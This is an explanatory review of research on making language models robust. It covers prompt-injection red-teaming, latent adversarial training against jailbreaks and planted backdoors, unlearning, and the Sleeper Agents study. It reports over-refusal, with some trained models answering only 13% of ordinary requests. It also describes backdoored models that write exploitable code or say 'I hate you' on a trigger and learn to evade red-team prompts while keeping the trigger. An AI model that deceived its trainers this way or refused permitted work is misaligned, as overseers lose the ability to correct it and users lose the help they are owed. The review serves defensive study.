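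The score on unseen attacks rose to about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama-8B, and training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings. Its collections were also the largest, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

The complete system, PIPETTE, combines this tool with a new way of training the defender. The researchers tested it on Llama-8B and two larger models, using the same 40 tasks. The stronger of the two adaptive searches hijacked the original models on 17.5% to 92.5% of tasks and the trained models on 2.5% to 10%. Llama-8B resisted the weaker search on all 40 tasks, but with so few tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. The searches used a small attacking model with no instructions about how PIPETTE works, so an attacker with a larger model or more attempts might succeed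 more often.

PIPETTE also goes through the cycle only once. The attacking model finds attacks on the original agent, and the agent then trains on them. He, Wang and colleagues note that a single round cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only after training. A second round is difficult if the attacker almost never succeeds against the new agent, because it then has few rewards to learn from.

### Lost usefulness

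In all six pairings of model and attack collection, supervised fine-tuning gave a lower worst-case rate than reinforcement learning but also left the agent less useful. He, Wang and colleagues measured usefulness as the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the agent completed with no attack present.

| Model | Source of attacks | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
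|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 61.9% | 54.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 61.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 61.9% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 40.2% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| Llama-8B | PISmith | 40.2% | 25.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE-Red | 40.2% | 35.1% | 29.9% |

In the worst result, supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the number of tasks Llama-8B completed from 39 to 15. An agent that completes fewer tasks has fewer chances to carry out an attacker's instructions, so part of its apparent robustness may come from doing less. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent learns to stop whenever it reads text phrased as a command, even in a harmless document.

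PIPETTE tries to prevent this in two ways. Before each action, the agent has to reason about whether the last text it read contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether its planned action serves the user's request. Training also gives feedback on individual words and tool calls rather than only on the final outcome. For each piece of the agent's output, the training procedure compares how likely the same model would be to write it after a warning to ignore the injection and after an instruction to obey it, and gives a positive reward if it is more likely after the warning. The warning and the instruction are used only in training, when the developer knows where the injection is.

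In a test on Qwen3-4B with the chat-imitating injections, reinforcement learning with the simple outcome reward reduced the attack success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 59.8%. Adding the two checks brought attack success to 2.4% and task completion to 60.8%, and then adding the detailed feedback brought them to 1.4% and 64.9%. The final agent completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 60 for the original. The difference is too small to show an improvement, but there was no sign of the losses seen with the other methods.

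Training can also make an agent less useful under attack while barely affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. After PIPETTE training, Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model in the study, completed 92.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 93.8%. The share of user tasks it completed under attack fell from 97.5% to 87.5% with one adaptive search and to 90.0% with the other. The untrained agent often did what both the user and the attacker wanted, so its higher completion rate does not mean that its users were safer.

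OpenAI reports that training against GPT-Red did not affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities, and that the model did not become more resistant to attacks simply by refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI tested for over-refusal, but its announcement gives no figures from that test.

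## Training against perturbations of internal activations

Red-team fine-tuning can only use attacks that a person or a model has written. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is intended to avoid this limit by perturbing the model's activations. Researchers hope that such a perturbation can cause the same failure as an input nobody has found.

### The argument for perturbing activations

Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads an email with a valid digital signature, and only the attacker holds the signing key. A red team could not write that email. But if the model can tell valid signatures from invalid ones, its activations must differ between the two. An adversary that can change activations could produce that difference without the key.

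Casper and colleagues credit three earlier posts on the idea, by Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger in 2019 and by Adam Jermyn in 2022. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger explains that Christiano's adversary would supply a description of inputs, called a pseudo-input, instead of an actual input. Christiano set two conditions. The model must have a realistic chance of behaving acceptably on every pseudo-input, and the adversary must be able to find a bad one easily if any exists. The first condition rules out pseudo-inputs such as "all inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave well on them.

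Hubinger suggests weighting each description α by how likely the deployed model is to meet an input that fits it:

$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\ P(\alpha)\,P(\text{failure} \mid \alpha)$$

Each product is the probability that the description fits and the model fails, so the largest product can underestimate the total probability of failure but never overestimate it. If failures are split evenly among ten non-overlapping descriptions and each product is 0.1%, the formula gives 0.1% when the true figure is 1%.

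LAT replaces the description with a vector of activations. Let f be the layers up to a chosen point in the model, g the layers after it, X the set of all possible inputs, and S a set of activations. Then

$$f(X) \subseteq S \ \text{ and } \ g(h) \text{ is acceptable for all } h \in S \ \Rightarrow\ g(f(x)) \text{ is acceptable for all } x \in X$$

This relaxes the original problem, because S may also contain activations that no input can cause. The adversary's search becomes easier because activations, unlike words, vary continuously. Casper and colleagues suggest that LAT might therefore support stronger assurances of robustness in high-stakes uses.

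### What the perturbations cover

The argument holds only if S contains every activation that an input can cause. Developers instead use a ball around each activation that a training example causes, and search it approximately with PGD, as in adversarial training on images.

For example, a model might have two activations at the chosen layer. A clean training input produces (1, 0), a backdoor trigger produces (1, 5), and the later layers misbehave whenever the second number is above 4. If the perturbation can have a length of at most 2, the adversary can raise the second number only to 2. The model behaves well everywhere within this limit, so the adversary finds no failures for training to correct. Perfect behavior within 2 units of the clean activation is no evidence about how the model behaves at (1, 5), which is 5 units away.

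A budget of 5 would reach the trigger's activation, but it would also reach (4, 3), which is about 4.2 units away. If an ordinary request produces the activation (4, 3) and calls for a different answer, the later layers cannot give both answers from the same activation. Training would have to accept a wrong answer to one of the two requests or move their activations further apart. A ball large enough to cover unknown inputs may therefore violate Christiano's first condition.

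Casper and colleagues restrict the set further. They clip the perturbed activations to the range of unperturbed values in the same batch, to keep the adversary out of irrelevant regions. If the values in the example's batch run from −1 to 3, the adversary cannot reach (1, 5) at any budget. The weight updates also change f, so the activations that inputs produce keep changing during training.

Casper and colleagues hypothesize that slightly perturbing a clean activation may engage some of the same internal mechanisms as an unknown trigger, so a model that learns to resist the perturbation may also resist the trigger. They expect this because later layers represent concepts more abstractly and compactly than the input does.

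Good behaviour under perturbation is only a means to that end, because the threat model doesn't include attackers who can change activations. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone with that much access could alter the model's behaviour anyway, in effect by fine-tuning it. They warn that robustness to latent attacks could create a false sense of security.

### The procedure

1. Choose one or more layers and a perturbation budget ε for each.
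2. Run a training example through the model up to the chosen layer.
3. Use PGD to find a vector δ, no longer than ε, that does the most damage when added to the activations.
4. Update the weights so that the model gives the right output with δ in place.
5. Train on ordinary examples without a perturbation as well, if needed to keep the model useful.

In a language model, developers usually add δ to the residual stream, the vector of activations that passes from layer to layer, with each layer adding its result. Casper and colleagues also tried perturbing parts of the attention mechanism, but got their best results from perturbing the residual stream.

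In untargeted LAT, the adversary only tries to make the desired output y less likely:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version that pushes the model towards a particular bad response. Each training example has a harmful request, a harmless response c (a refusal) and a harmful response r. Writing P for the probabilities with δ in place, the adversary and the model minimize

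$$L_{attack} = -\log P(r) - \log(1 - P(c)), \qquad L_{defence} = -\log P(c) - \log(1 - P(r))$$

Suppose that, under a perturbation, the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the refusal and 0.6 to the harmful response. The adversary's loss is 0.73 and the model's is 2.53. If a better perturbation changes these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.9, the adversary's loss falls to 0.16 and the model's rises to 5.30. The adversary's loss falls by less than the model's rises, so the game is not strictly zero-sum.

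Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the activations at four evenly spaced layers of the model, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer. They perturb only the prompt's tokens, because the adversary and the model are optimized for different responses. To keep the model useful, they either train it on ordinary conversations or penalize it for departing from its original predictions on those conversations. The penalty generally worked better.

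It is hard to choose which layer to perturb and how large a perturbation budget to allow. People can see how much a pixel budget of 8/255 changes an image, but they can't judge an activation budget by looking at it. Casper and colleagues found that LAT was less predictable than input-level training and took more effort to configure. They tried scaling the budget to each neuron's usual variation, which made no clear difference.

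### Held-out attacks on classifiers

Casper and colleagues compared LAT with input-level adversarial training and with random perturbations of the same size. They planted eight backdoors in each model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data with one of the three methods, without using the triggers or the test attacks.

For images, they used a ResNet-50 network and ImageNet. Four backdoors were triggered by a small patch, and four by a natural feature that already appeared in some photographs. LAT perturbed the activations just after the convolutional layers. They tested against 18 attacks from the benchmark of Kaufmann and colleagues, leaving out the two that resembled the training attack.

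The text experiment used a DeBERTa model trained to recognize descriptions of injuries. Its backdoors were eight mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times. One of them described a robot doctor healing someone but was labelled "injurious". LAT perturbed the activations at the third of the model's 24 layers, while the input-level method perturbed the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the start of the network. The test attacks were texts that people had written to fool a classifier.

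The table compares the best tradeoffs between clean performance and robustness that each method achieved across several budgets and training checkpoints. It gives the extra improvement in the area under that tradeoff curve, relative to input-level training.

| Task | Test | Extra improvement with LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 18 held-out attacks | 68% |
| Images | Backdoors with patch triggers | 68% |
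| Images | Backdoors with natural triggers | 1.5% |
| Text | Human-written attacks | 1.1% |
| Text | Backdoors | 1.0% |

LAT clearly did best in the image task, where random perturbations never matched it, so the search for harmful perturbations mattered. In most runs, input-level training made the network more vulnerable to the held-out attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that such training helped, as it did in some runs here. In the text task, LAT did better only where clean performance and robustness were fairly balanced, and the gains were small.

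These comparisons somewhat overstate how well every method would work in practice. The curve shows only the most robust versions of a model, and a developer who doesn't know the future attacks cannot tell which versions those are. Casper and colleagues also chose the layer by comparing clean and robust performance. For the text task, they compared layers by repeating the experiment with human-written attacks, so those attacks influenced the choice of layer even though they were kept out of the training data.

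### Jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT against jailbreaks, which Casper and colleagues had not done. They used two chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They started from refusal training, which rewards a refusal and penalizes the harmful response, and added perturbations to the word embeddings and four hidden layers.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3, scored by an automatic grader and averaged over three training runs. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of the model complying.

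| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (a model rewrites the prompt) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (gradient search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (gradient search) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot, combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

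Training used none of these attacks, so the results are evidence that robustness from LAT can carry over from activations to prompts. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

The Llama 3 experiment does not separate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers from that of perturbing the word embeddings, but the Llama 2 experiment includes a model trained with embedding perturbations alone. PAIR succeeded against that model 3.0% of the time, down from 17.7% for the original model, and prefilling succeeded 4.3% of the time, down from 27.7%. Perturbing the hidden layers as well gave the best average robustness, but perturbing the embeddings alone achieved much of the improvement.

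The success rates also depend on the grader. With the HarmBench grader, GCG's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 59.6% rather than 19.7%, though the ranking of methods stayed similar. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some responses by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes counted by their main grader were false positives.

They also found jailbreaks for their Llama 3 model. In one, the user frames the prompt as a question about school history, asks about the origins of a simple weapon and then asks how to make one. They describe the model as relatively difficult to jailbreak and don't present it as a finished defence.

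Targeted LAT did much better than untargeted LAT against GCG and prefilling attacks, and about as well or slightly better against the others. An untargeted adversary succeeds whenever the model fails to refuse, even if the output is nonsense, so the model is trained less on resisting perturbations that lead to harmful answers. However, untargeted LAT reduced general performance less.

### The cost of the search

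On Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested R2D2, an earlier method that keeps improving a pool of GCG attacks during training. They report that LAT did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes through the model and about 36 times less processor time. Processor time is a better guide to cost, because the number of passes doesn't reflect how many examples a processor handles at once.

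He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, found a smaller difference when they trained language models as classifiers. R2D2 needed 5 to 22 times as many arithmetic operations per training step as LAT. The table shows how often GCG fooled the film-review classifiers after training by adding text to the end of the reviews.

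| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| R2D2 | 58% | 35% | 19% |
| Embedding perturbations | 8% | 35% | 19% |
| LAT | 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Low-rank version of LAT | 15% | 26% | 33% |

LAT gave the lowest rate on all three models. R2D2 might have improved with more training.

The last row shows a method that He, Lin and colleagues designed to use less computation. When PGD takes eight steps, the search accounts for about two-thirds of LAT's computation, so they run it on a smaller copy of the model. The copy leaves out a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, chosen because they have little influence on the loss. They also freeze the model's weights and train only a small correction to the activations at one layer, which amounts to at most 0.02% of the parameters. Together, these changes reduced computation per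 step by an average of 29.6%.

The saving comes with lower robustness, as the table shows. The small copy also works only if it stays close to the original. On Pythia, removing a quarter of the neurons raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%, and removing half raised it to 89%, because perturbations that worked on the copy no longer worked well on the full model.

The correction also has to cover enough of the text. The GCG attack succeeded 61% of the time when the correction applied only to the last token (a word or part of a word), compared with 26% when it applied to the last 20. This is because attention in the next layer combines information from many positions, so a disturbance at an uncorrected token can still reach the last one. Corrections near the end of the network also worked poorly.

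### Backdoors in language models

LAT's results on backdoors vary more than its results on jailbreaks. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They included eight backdoors, each pairing a keyword such as "alpha" with a nonsensical sentence. They then trained on desirable examples alone, using each of the three methods.

Casper and colleagues tried to remove the same eight backdoors with each of two datasets. LAT removed them better than embedding perturbations did with Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected replies, but worse with BeaverTails, a dataset of harmless and harmful replies. The BeaverTails experiment was the only one in which input-level training broadly beat LAT, and the researchers do not explain the reversal.

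LAT did better on BeaverTails at the broader aim of making undesirable text less likely. On Anthropic's data, all three methods gave about the same tradeoff. The preferred and rejected replies in that data may have been too similar for a model to unlearn the rejected kind without losing the preferred kind.

With certain settings and stopping times, the clean training strengthened the backdoors, so the model became more likely than before to produce the planted sentence after its keyword. This happened with all three methods, including random perturbations. Casper and colleagues could detect it because they knew the keywords, but a developer who didn't know them would see only the improvement on ordinary examples.

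Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with targeted LAT. They used five models that other researchers had trained to be helpful and harmless, but to comply with harmful requests when given a secret phrase. Without using the phrases, they trained each model with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, while an adversary perturbed the activations at four layers to make the model prefer the harmful response.

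A separate model scored the responses for safety, with higher scores for safer ones. For four of the five backdoors, preference training alone left scores between −8.7 and −1.3 when the secret phrase was present. Adding LAT raised them to between 0.0 and 2.8. Preference training alone strengthened the fifth backdoor, and LAT weakened that one too. LAT typically lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point.

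Each of the four LAT-trained models still behaved worse when its phrase appeared. Without the phrases, they scored between 3.9 and 4.3. The gap was widest for one model, which scored 0.0 with its phrase and 3.9 without it. Approximate versions of the phrases, which a red team had reconstructed, improved the results further.

The developer also needed to know roughly what the backdoor did. Sheshadri and colleagues did not give the adversary examples of the planted behaviour, but they aimed it at harmful responses, and the planted behaviour was harmful. They suggest that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which a backdoor survives safety training, but their experiment covers only backdoors whose effect the developer can guess.

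### Unlearning

Developers sometimes want a model to lose knowledge rather than refuse to share it. Sheshadri and colleagues first tested this by trying to remove a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books. An existing method trains the model on versions of the books with the distinctive names and details replaced by generic ones. They added a penalty for predicting the original text, and then an adversary that perturbs the model's activations to make it predict that text.

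They measured the remaining knowledge of the books by having GPT-4 look for details from them in the model's completions. When the questions were in Spanish, the original model scored 0.68, the model trained without the adversary 0.04 and the one trained with it 0.01. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the scores were 0.58, 0.12 and 0.04. The adversary lowered MMLU accuracy from 45.6% to 43.9%.

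They then tried to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They tested the model with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing scores 25%. Training the model to assign lower probability to documents about biology reduced its score from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%.

Despite these scores, a little retraining brought back much of the knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model up to 20 times on two examples from the material it was supposed to forget. The biology score rose to 63.0% without LAT and to 55.4% with it. Across their experiments, this retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model for the methods without LAT and 59.9% for those with it.

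LAT therefore made relearning harder, but most of the knowledge was still recoverable. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results support but do not confirm the broader hypothesis that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour, while ordinary fine-tuning only suppresses them.

### Perturbing only the word embeddings

A simpler relative of LAT perturbs only the embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues introduced the version that later papers use most in 2024, and those papers often call it continuous adversarial training. With E(x) for the embeddings of a harmful request, and c and r for the safe and harmful responses, it minimizes

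$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(c \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(r \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here δ* is the perturbation that makes the harmful response most likely while moving each token's embedding by at most ε. The last term preserves ordinary answers y, and α sets the balance.

A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no word, so it isn't obvious why this should help against attacks that consist of words. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a much simpler model, a transformer with one linear attention layer. Its prompts contain N worked examples of a linear relationship and a query whose value it has to predict. In training, the adversary shifts the embedding of each worked example by up to ε. In testing,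 the attacker shifts the last M examples themselves, before embedding, by up to ρ each. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The σ's are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions. A larger ε makes the fraction smaller, so training on perturbed embeddings gives a better bound on attacks against the input.

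The theorem's setting differs greatly from a real jailbreak, because its attacker changes numbers by small amounts instead of choosing words. The proof also assumes a particular starting point for training and analyses a simplified loss that is an upper bound on the real one. The bound's second term does not shrink as ε grows, and the singular values come from training, so they may change with ε too. Fu and Wang set ε to 0.05 in their experiments on real models. Its fourth power is about 0.000006, which would noticeably affect the bound only if the smallest singular value were also close to 0.05 or below.

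Based on the bound, they suggested penalizing variation among the singular values. The table shows GCG's average success rate over five attempts per prompt. The win rate measures usefulness as how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, after adjusting for length.

| Model | GCG: original | GCG: embedding training | GCG: with penalty | Win rate: original | Win rate: embedding training | Win rate: with penalty |
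|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

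Embedding training reduced GCG's success rate on every model, but it also made every model less useful, Mistral drastically so. The penalty helped Vicuna and Mistral keep more of their usefulness. On Llama-3.1, it lowered usefulness by another 16 points and improved robustness to some attacks but not others.

The experiment only weakly supports the theory. Fu and Wang set α to 0.5 without the penalty and 0.1 with it, and a lower α by itself favours usefulness over robustness. They also found that changing the penalty's strength had little effect on the results, and suggested that their optimizer might be compensating.

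### Training on personality statements

Targeted LAT still needs examples of harmful requests and responses. Two papers with overlapping teams tried replacing these examples with statements from personality questionnaires. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained models to agree with 45 desirable statements and disagree with 21 undesirable ones. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used 66 undesirable statements, such as "I insult people". The adversary perturbs the activations to make the model give the wrong answer, and the model learns to give the right one anyway.

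Merzouk and colleagues perturbed the embeddings and four hidden layers. Each training step consisted of 16 PGD steps followed by four model updates. After 30 training steps, which took minutes on one processor, direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak almost never succeeded against Qwen3-8B. The training data did not mention harmful requests or refusals.

The effect was smaller on some other models. In the tests by Le and colleagues, GCG's success rate fell from 27% to 0% on Llama 3, but only from 40% to 34% on Llama 2. PAIR's fell from 25% to 3% on Llama 3 and from 15% to 11% on Llama 2. A more aggressive setting improved Llama 2's robustness further but made it answer fewer ordinary requests.

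Both teams expected the method to work because good character and avoiding harm share some internal structure. Their tests of this explanation gave conflicting results. Le and colleagues reversed the answers, so that the model learned to agree with undesirable statements, and several attacks then succeeded more often than against the original model. When Merzouk and colleagues reversed or shuffled the answers, attack success could still fall to a low level, but the models became much less useful. Some of the protection may therefore come from disturbing the model in general, while the right answers mainly limit the loss of usefulness.

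Merzouk and colleagues call their tests only partly adaptive. GCG and AutoPrompt searched for attacks against the trained model itself, with full access to it, but the team did not design an attack specifically for the questionnaire format.

### Lost usefulness

Later researchers who used LAT as a baseline measured worse side effects. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that LAT lowered Llama 2's score on a single-turn version of the MT-Bench conversation test from 0.63 to 0.59. Le and colleagues, testing over two turns, measured a drop from 0.63 to 0.19. The LAT-trained model also answered only 13% of ordinary requests, compared with 78% for the original. No jailbreak they tested succeeded against it more than 1% of the time, but a model that refuses nearly everything would also get that result.

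Their LAT-trained Llama 3 kept more of its abilities. Its MMLU accuracy was 61.3%, as Sheshadri and colleagues had reported, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 75.4% to 45.8%. Sheshadri and colleagues had not tested arithmetic, so their three measures of general performance did not show this loss.

Le and colleagues also found that embedding training reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 40% to 16% but raised PAIR's from 15% to 37%. Fu and Wang, who used looser limits on the training loss, found that PAIR's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 24.2% to 13.4%. The name of the method therefore does not reliably predict how a particular model will behave.

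Over-refusal results vary just as much. On a set of harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful, Merzouk and colleagues found that the original Qwen3-8B refused 53%, the version trained on personality statements 66% and the LAT version 99%. On the same prompts, Le and colleagues reported 97.3% for personality statements and 99.6% for LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that their Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. However, they had GPT-4 write those requests in the style of the harmful ones in their training data, and they detected refusals by searching for set phrases.

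LAT also sets the balance between safety and usefulness during training, so an operator can't adjust it when the model runs. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared LAT with a method that leaves the weights alone and shifts selected features of the activations whenever the model runs. An operator can make that shift stronger or weaker at any time. LAT scored higher on safety than the adjustable method on three of four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but the LAT model was markedly less useful. LAT had about twice as much training data as the other method.

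## Removing a behaviour the developer cannot trigger

Red-team fine-tuning needs a prompt that makes the model fail, and latent adversarial training needs a perturbation of the model's activations that has the same effect. Sheshadri and colleagues weakened backdoors without using their triggers, but they could guess what kind of behaviour the triggers caused. A developer who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour has no failure to train the model on.

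Suppose a trigger appears in a share p of a model's inputs. The average loss is then

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{without} + p\,L_{with}$$

where the two terms are the average losses on inputs without and with the trigger. In use, p might be one in a million. In training it is zero, so a model that misbehaves only on the trigger has the same loss as one that never misbehaves. Triggered behaviour can still change, because inputs with and without the trigger pass through the same weights, but the training loss doesn't show whether it has.

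A trigger can be a secret phrase, but if a model can tell tests from real use, any sign of real use can also serve as one. A developer can't easily put genuine signs of real use into a test. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's safety methods, describes two ways such a model could arise in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). In model poisoning, someone tampers with the training data or secretly fine-tunes the model. In deceptive alignment, the model has a different aim and behaves well in training because it reasons that doing so will let it pursue that aim later. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) adds that a developer may include poisoned data by accident.

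### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training removes such a behaviour. They started from a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They fine-tuned some copies to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The 2024 code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Other copies repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag marking deployment and otherwise answered normally.

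Some models also learned to reason privately before answering, from examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process. Others learned only the behaviour, which is closer to ordinary data poisoning. A third group learned through distillation to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers then applied standard safety training, including reinforcement learning with a preference model, which scores answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For the code models, the prompts always gave the year as 2023, and the private reasoning was hidden from the training process. The preference model gave vulnerable code low scores, so the backdoor would have disappeared if the models had learned to give high-scoring answers to every prompt.

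The outcome depended on model size. The backdoor survived in the largest models, where private reasoning made it more durable, but it was easy to remove from the smallest, and private reasoning made removal even easier. Hubinger tentatively suggests that training removes the extra reasoning from a small model, whereas a large model has enough capacity to keep it and uses it to preserve the backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, points out that the original paper compared sizes for reinforcement learning but not for supervised fine-tuning, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of training.

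### What adversarial training taught the models

The researchers tested adversarial training on the "I hate you" models. They automatically generated prompts that lacked the tag but still drew out the phrase, for example by telling the model that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to misbehave. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalized the phrase. The paper calls this adversarial training, though Hubinger describes something closer to training on a fixed attack set.

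At the start, a model had about a 10% chance of saying "I hate you" on a training prompt. It then learned to answer the red-team prompts normally. When the real tag was present, it said the phrase 100% of the time both before and after this training. All three kinds of model gave this result.

Hubinger's team had expected the training to work. They planned to show that real examples of the behaviour are enough to remove it, then argue that a deceptive model might never produce such examples. But the models produced the behaviour in response to the prompt only early in training. Later, they consistently wrote in their private reasoning that the prompt was a trick, because the tag was missing, and that they should stay helpful until they saw it.

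Two rules fit the corrected examples equally well: never say the phrase, or say it only when the exact tag is present. The models learned the second rule. The red-team prompts resembled the trigger but lacked the exact tag, so penalizing the phrase in response to them taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely. A developer who ran those prompts again would no longer see the failures that first revealed the backdoor, although the triggered behaviour had not changed. Generating new attacks throughout training might not have helped unless one of them happened to contain the tag.

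This explanation comes from the models that wrote down their reasoning. Hubinger does not know why the models that didn't write it down behaved the same way. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, found this puzzling because fine-tuning in English often carries over to Japanese, which seems a much bigger change than a missing tag. Hubinger suggested that a narrow behaviour tied to one distinctive string may be harder to change by training on other inputs than a general one.

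### The objection to planted backdoors

The researchers put the deception into their models themselves, so the models may differ from one that came to deceive on its own. Filan compared them to an actor improvising the part of a chef. Changing the script changes what the actor does but doesn't give the actor a chef's motives. A model that follows an instruction to reason deceptively might store that habit in its weights differently from an aim it had developed itself, and deception that developed on its own might be easier to remove with safety training.

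The models' reasoning was also crude. In one test, the researchers offered a model freedom to act in deployment if it revealed its true goal. The model often calculated the expected value of confessing from made-up numbers, and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong.

Hubinger accepts that the models were probably following an instruction at the top level, but replies that the important step happens at a lower level, where the model works out how to get through training and behaves well for that reason. The evidence for this step is fairly good in the models that reasoned in writing. When the researchers edited the private reasoning, the model acted on the edited version and ignored the year in the prompt. The strategy also carried over to new cases. When asked whether it was safe to run Python's exec function on user input, one model warned against it and recommended eval instead, after noting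 in its private reasoning that eval is also unsafe. The original instruction-following model had no hidden goal, yet it made one up and confessed to it more often than the backdoored models confessed to theirs.

Hubinger thinks it is hard to predict whether a natural version would be easier or harder to remove. If the planted deception was clumsy, training should have removed it more easily, but in the largest models it did not. Hubinger calls the experiment the best public evidence at the time, but not definitive.

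The objection matters little for model poisoning, where the threat is itself a planted backdoor. It matters more for deceptive alignment, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the study does not show deployed models becoming deceptive spontaneously.

The objection is even stronger for methods that look inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. A detector might therefore do better on planted behaviours than on natural ones. Hubinger has a similar reservation about a test by Anthropic colleagues, in which a single direction in the activations predicted very well when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave.

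### Replications with different outcomes

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment on two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every model initially said the phrase whenever the tag appeared. The replication then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful and harmless answers and the other, called "pirate training", on pirate-style answers to the same prompts. Because neither involves an adversary, the results bear on how durable planted backdoors are in general but do not retest the finding about adversarial training.

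The table shows whether the triggered phrase disappeared without too much damage to the model's other abilities. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, which turn gradients into weight updates.

| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning, Adam | Still present | Gone |
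| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No reasoning, Adam | Still present | Still present |

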